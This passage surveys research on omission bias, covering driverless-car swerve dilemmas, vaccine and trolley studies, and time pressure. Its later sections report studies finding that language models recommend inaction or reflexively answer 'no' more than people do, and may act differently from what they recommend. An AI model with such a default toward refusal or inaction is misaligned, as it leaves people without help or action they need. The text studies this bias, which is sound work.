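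Under the moderate deontologist's rule, *A* > *kS*, a person who stays when staying carries an 80% risk and acting carries a 50% risk behaves as if *k* were at least 1.6. That is a fairly weak constraint. With the *k* of 5 used earlier for the database, the car would have to stay even if the risk were 80% from staying and 20% from acting.

Fewer people chose the default of staying when they did not know the risk to the bystander, perhaps because they could no longer tell when swerving was more dangerous. Their preferences also depended less on the risk to the pedestrian.

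The second experiment, with 766 people, tested how a collision changes people's views on how the car should behave. The outcome made no difference if the car had stayed in its lane. If it had swerved, about 40% of participants preferred swerving when it hit no one, but fewer than 20% did when it hit someone.

The car had the same information before the swerve in both versions, so the outcome was a poor reason to change the verdict. The *Restatement*'s comment on emergencies warns against this mistake when judging a person who had to decide quickly. Participants made it when the car swerved but not when it stayed. A company whose cars swerved could therefore lose public support after one bad outcome, even if swerving had reduced injuries overall.

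Lab Manager explains the preference by saying that staying follows the general rules of driving, gives the car more control and needs no information about the alternatives. These reasons are practical and epistemic rather than moral. Participants may also have objected to a car mounting the pavement, or to endangering someone uninvolved. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking about a car already heading for the pavement that would have to steer back into the road to spare the bystander.

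### Smaller preferences in other surveys

On the Moral Machine website, volunteers decided whom a driverless car should kill. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. They estimated how much each of nine features changed a character's chance of survival. Being in the group that would survive if the car stayed on course raised that chance by only about 6 percentage points, the smallest of the nine effects. Being in the larger group raised it by about 50 points.

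In an otherwise even choice, a 6-point effect means that people spare the same characters about 53% of the time when that requires staying on course and 47% when it requires swerving. This effect could settle a close decision but would seldom outweigh an extra life.

Staying means different things in the two studies. In the Moral Machine, the car's brakes have failed, so it carries on into whoever is ahead. In Meder and colleagues' scenario, the car makes an emergency stop. People may favour braking in the lane because it looks like careful driving, and care much less about whether the car changes direction. The Moral Machine also made every death certain, which removed the worry that a swerve might go wrong.

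In a representative survey about everyday driving, 1,807 people in Germany positioned a driverless car between two other vehicles, starting from a random position. Inaction was not an option, because a car always has to take some position on the road. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, even when they imagined themselves riding in the driverless car.

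These participants accepted a higher chance of a collision, and put more of the risk on one vehicle, to make the worst collision less likely. This suggests that people have no general objection to a car redistributing danger. The result does not contradict Meder and colleagues' findings, because the risks here were tiny and everyone was already in traffic.

People may also hold machines to a different standard. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, found that people expected robots more than humans to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed robots more when they did not. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, report that people and language models are both biased toward blaming driverless cars. A company that chooses braking to avoid blame might therefore still get a lot of blame.

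### Omission bias and whether it is an error

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. In a scenario from Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron (1991), a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make the opponent ill. The player recommends the dressing in one ending, while in the other the opponent orders it first and the player says nothing. Many participants thought recommending the dressing was worse than staying silent, although the player wanted the same result both times.

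*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) described a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but cause some deaths itself. Many participants would not give their child a vaccine that carried a slightly lower risk than the flu. On average, those who refused would accept no more than about 5 vaccine deaths in 10,000.

Researchers disagree about how common this reluctance is. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) criticised how the vaccination studies measured it, and found little sign of it in their own experiments. Baron and Ritov defended the finding in 2004. The evidence that people condemn harmful actions more than harmful inaction seems stronger, since a 2020 replication of the tennis experiment succeeded.

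A second disagreement is whether the preference is a mistake. Baron thinks it is, because it leads people to choose worse outcomes. A defender of the doing/allowing distinction can reply that calling the preference a bias assumes that only outcomes matter.

Woollard defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a way to protect people from being imposed on by others. This defence works better in some cases than others. In the vaccine example, the same child faces both risks, so refusing the vaccine protects nobody else. In the vehicle case, moving onto the pavement would shift the risk from the pedestrian to a bystander, so a preference for inaction is easier to defend. In the database case, if one company would bear the loss either way, refusing a deletion that is clearly the smaller loss looks more like the vaccine error, unless the agent lacks permission to delete.

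Haidt and Baron (1996) found that people distinguished less between acts and omissions when someone's role made that person responsible for preventing the harm. People might therefore be less forgiving of an agent that fails to act when it is in charge of the server than when it merely has access to it.

### Whether haste changes moral choices

If people favour inaction because it is their first reaction, time pressure should strengthen that preference. In *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011), Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig found some support for this. People who answered quickly were less willing to kill one person to save several, but only in dilemmas where the killing was an especially severe violation.

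A larger study did not find the effect. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) gave four trolley-type dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task changed their moral judgements. The study was not an exact repeat because it used different dilemmas, but an effect that disappears when the dilemmas change is a weak basis for predicting behaviour on a road.

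Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one. Most of those who chose to save more lives in their considered answer had already chosen this in their immediate one. Quick answers therefore do not always favour inaction.

Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five could be following a moral rule, indifferent to the numbers or reluctant to act. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) separated these explanations by varying whether acting broke a rule and whether it led to the better result. Giving people a distracting mental task increased their general preference for inaction without making them more attached to rules. This is some evidence that people favour doing nothing when their attention is strained, though distraction is not the same as a deadline.

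Darius-Aurel Frank and colleagues (2019) reported that people who answered intuitively were more likely to sacrifice a car's passenger than a pedestrian. Leon Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) had people steer a virtual car towards one of two obstacles and found that severe time pressure made their choices less consistent. Designers who want to copy human values should therefore be wary of using choices that people made in a hurry.

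### Language models that prefer inaction, or the word "no"

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares language models with people in four studies. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that in the first study, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas. The models were more likely than the people to recommend doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. The same pattern appeared with reworded dilemmas and with everyday problems from Reddit.

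The models also tended to answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. These answers contradict each other, so they show a bias toward the word "no" rather than toward inaction.

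Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 218 pairs of scenarios in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. Someone who thinks the deer should die would ask for it to be killed in the first version and do nothing in the second. A model that does nothing in both prefers inaction itself, since the deer lives in one version and dies in the other.

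| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Most of the 13 models that Lee and colleagues tested chose inaction both times more often than they chose action both times, but three did the opposite. Larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones from the same family. The test used scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed, which raises the rates above those for ordinary dilemmas. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3 and three other models, the average rate was 16.6% on these scenarios and 7.5% on a random sample. No people took the test, so it does not show whether newer models still have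 a stronger omission bias than humans.

Another weakness of the test is that "no" means inaction in both versions of every scenario, so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to prefer inaction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured such biases on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last. This may explain some of its 17.9%, though the questions were different. GPT-5.6 Luna instead had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whatever its label.

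Huang found that when models described their decision in their own words, two other models could classify 97.5% of the answers and almost always agreed with each other. A better test of omission bias would present both versions of the deer scenario and ask for free-text answers.

Instructions can also change the result. When Lee and colleagues told eight models to reason step by step, the average rate of double inaction fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, but double action rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Telling models to give a tentative answer and then imagine the same situation with the default reversed raised double inaction to 56.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that models may defend a preference for inaction once they have stated it. A developer who wants an agent to reconsider its default should therefore test the wording first.

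In familiar cases, models may favour acting. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five frontier models all judged it permissible to divert the trolley towards one worker to save five. Their training data probably included many discussions of this problem, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would judge a less familiar case, such as a runaway database job.

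### Where a model's preference comes from

Cheung and colleagues' last study compared versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases, but the version without that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier concludes that training models towards what companies and users consider good chatbot behaviour caused the biases. This is plausible, because a chatbot rarely looks bad for declining to recommend a drastic step, but the study tested only one family of models.

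A developer might instead want a model to treat causing harm as worse than allowing it for a principled reason. The "deontological agent" constitution in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* includes that principle. After training on narrow sets of examples written to fit the constitution, a small model agreed with at least 94% of a set of deontological statements, up from 63%. But these were general statements about duties and rules, and the study did not test whether the model judged causing harm to be worse than allowing it. The result is therefore not evidence about what the model would say in an emergency.

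A model's judgement may also differ from what it does. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), models gave the rule-breaking option an average probability of 44% when they had to act immediately and 26% when they deliberated about what was right, so an agent that recommends leaving the files alone might still delete them.

### What surveys can tell designers

Surveys can establish what people accept and expect, which is directly relevant to the practical reason for keeping to the default. If most pedestrians expect a car to brake in its lane, a swerve is more likely to surprise them. But opinion surveys are only indirect evidence of how pedestrians will react, because a person may approve of braking and still jump the wrong way. Expectations can also change as people get used to automated vehicles, so a company should repeat its surveys.

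People's preferences do not settle what an agent should do. Moral Machine participants strongly favoured sparing the young over the old, yet the German Ethics Commission prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by age. The Commission had to argue that a car should not act on this preference, even if the survey measured it accurately.

Moral judgements are still some evidence of what is right, since philosophers also rely on them in thought experiments about trolleys and boulders. They are better evidence when they stay the same despite changes that should not matter, such as a lucky outcome or a reworded question. By that standard, the judgements of Meder and colleagues' participants were more reliable about staying than about swerving. But a stable judgement can still be wrong, as many long-lived prejudices have been.

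Asking people to take a different point of view can change their answers. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) asked people what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. They then gave more support to policies that saved more lives, including policies for automated vehicles. The question suits designers because they also choose a policy without knowing who will be in the road. A person on the pavement could still object to that policy.
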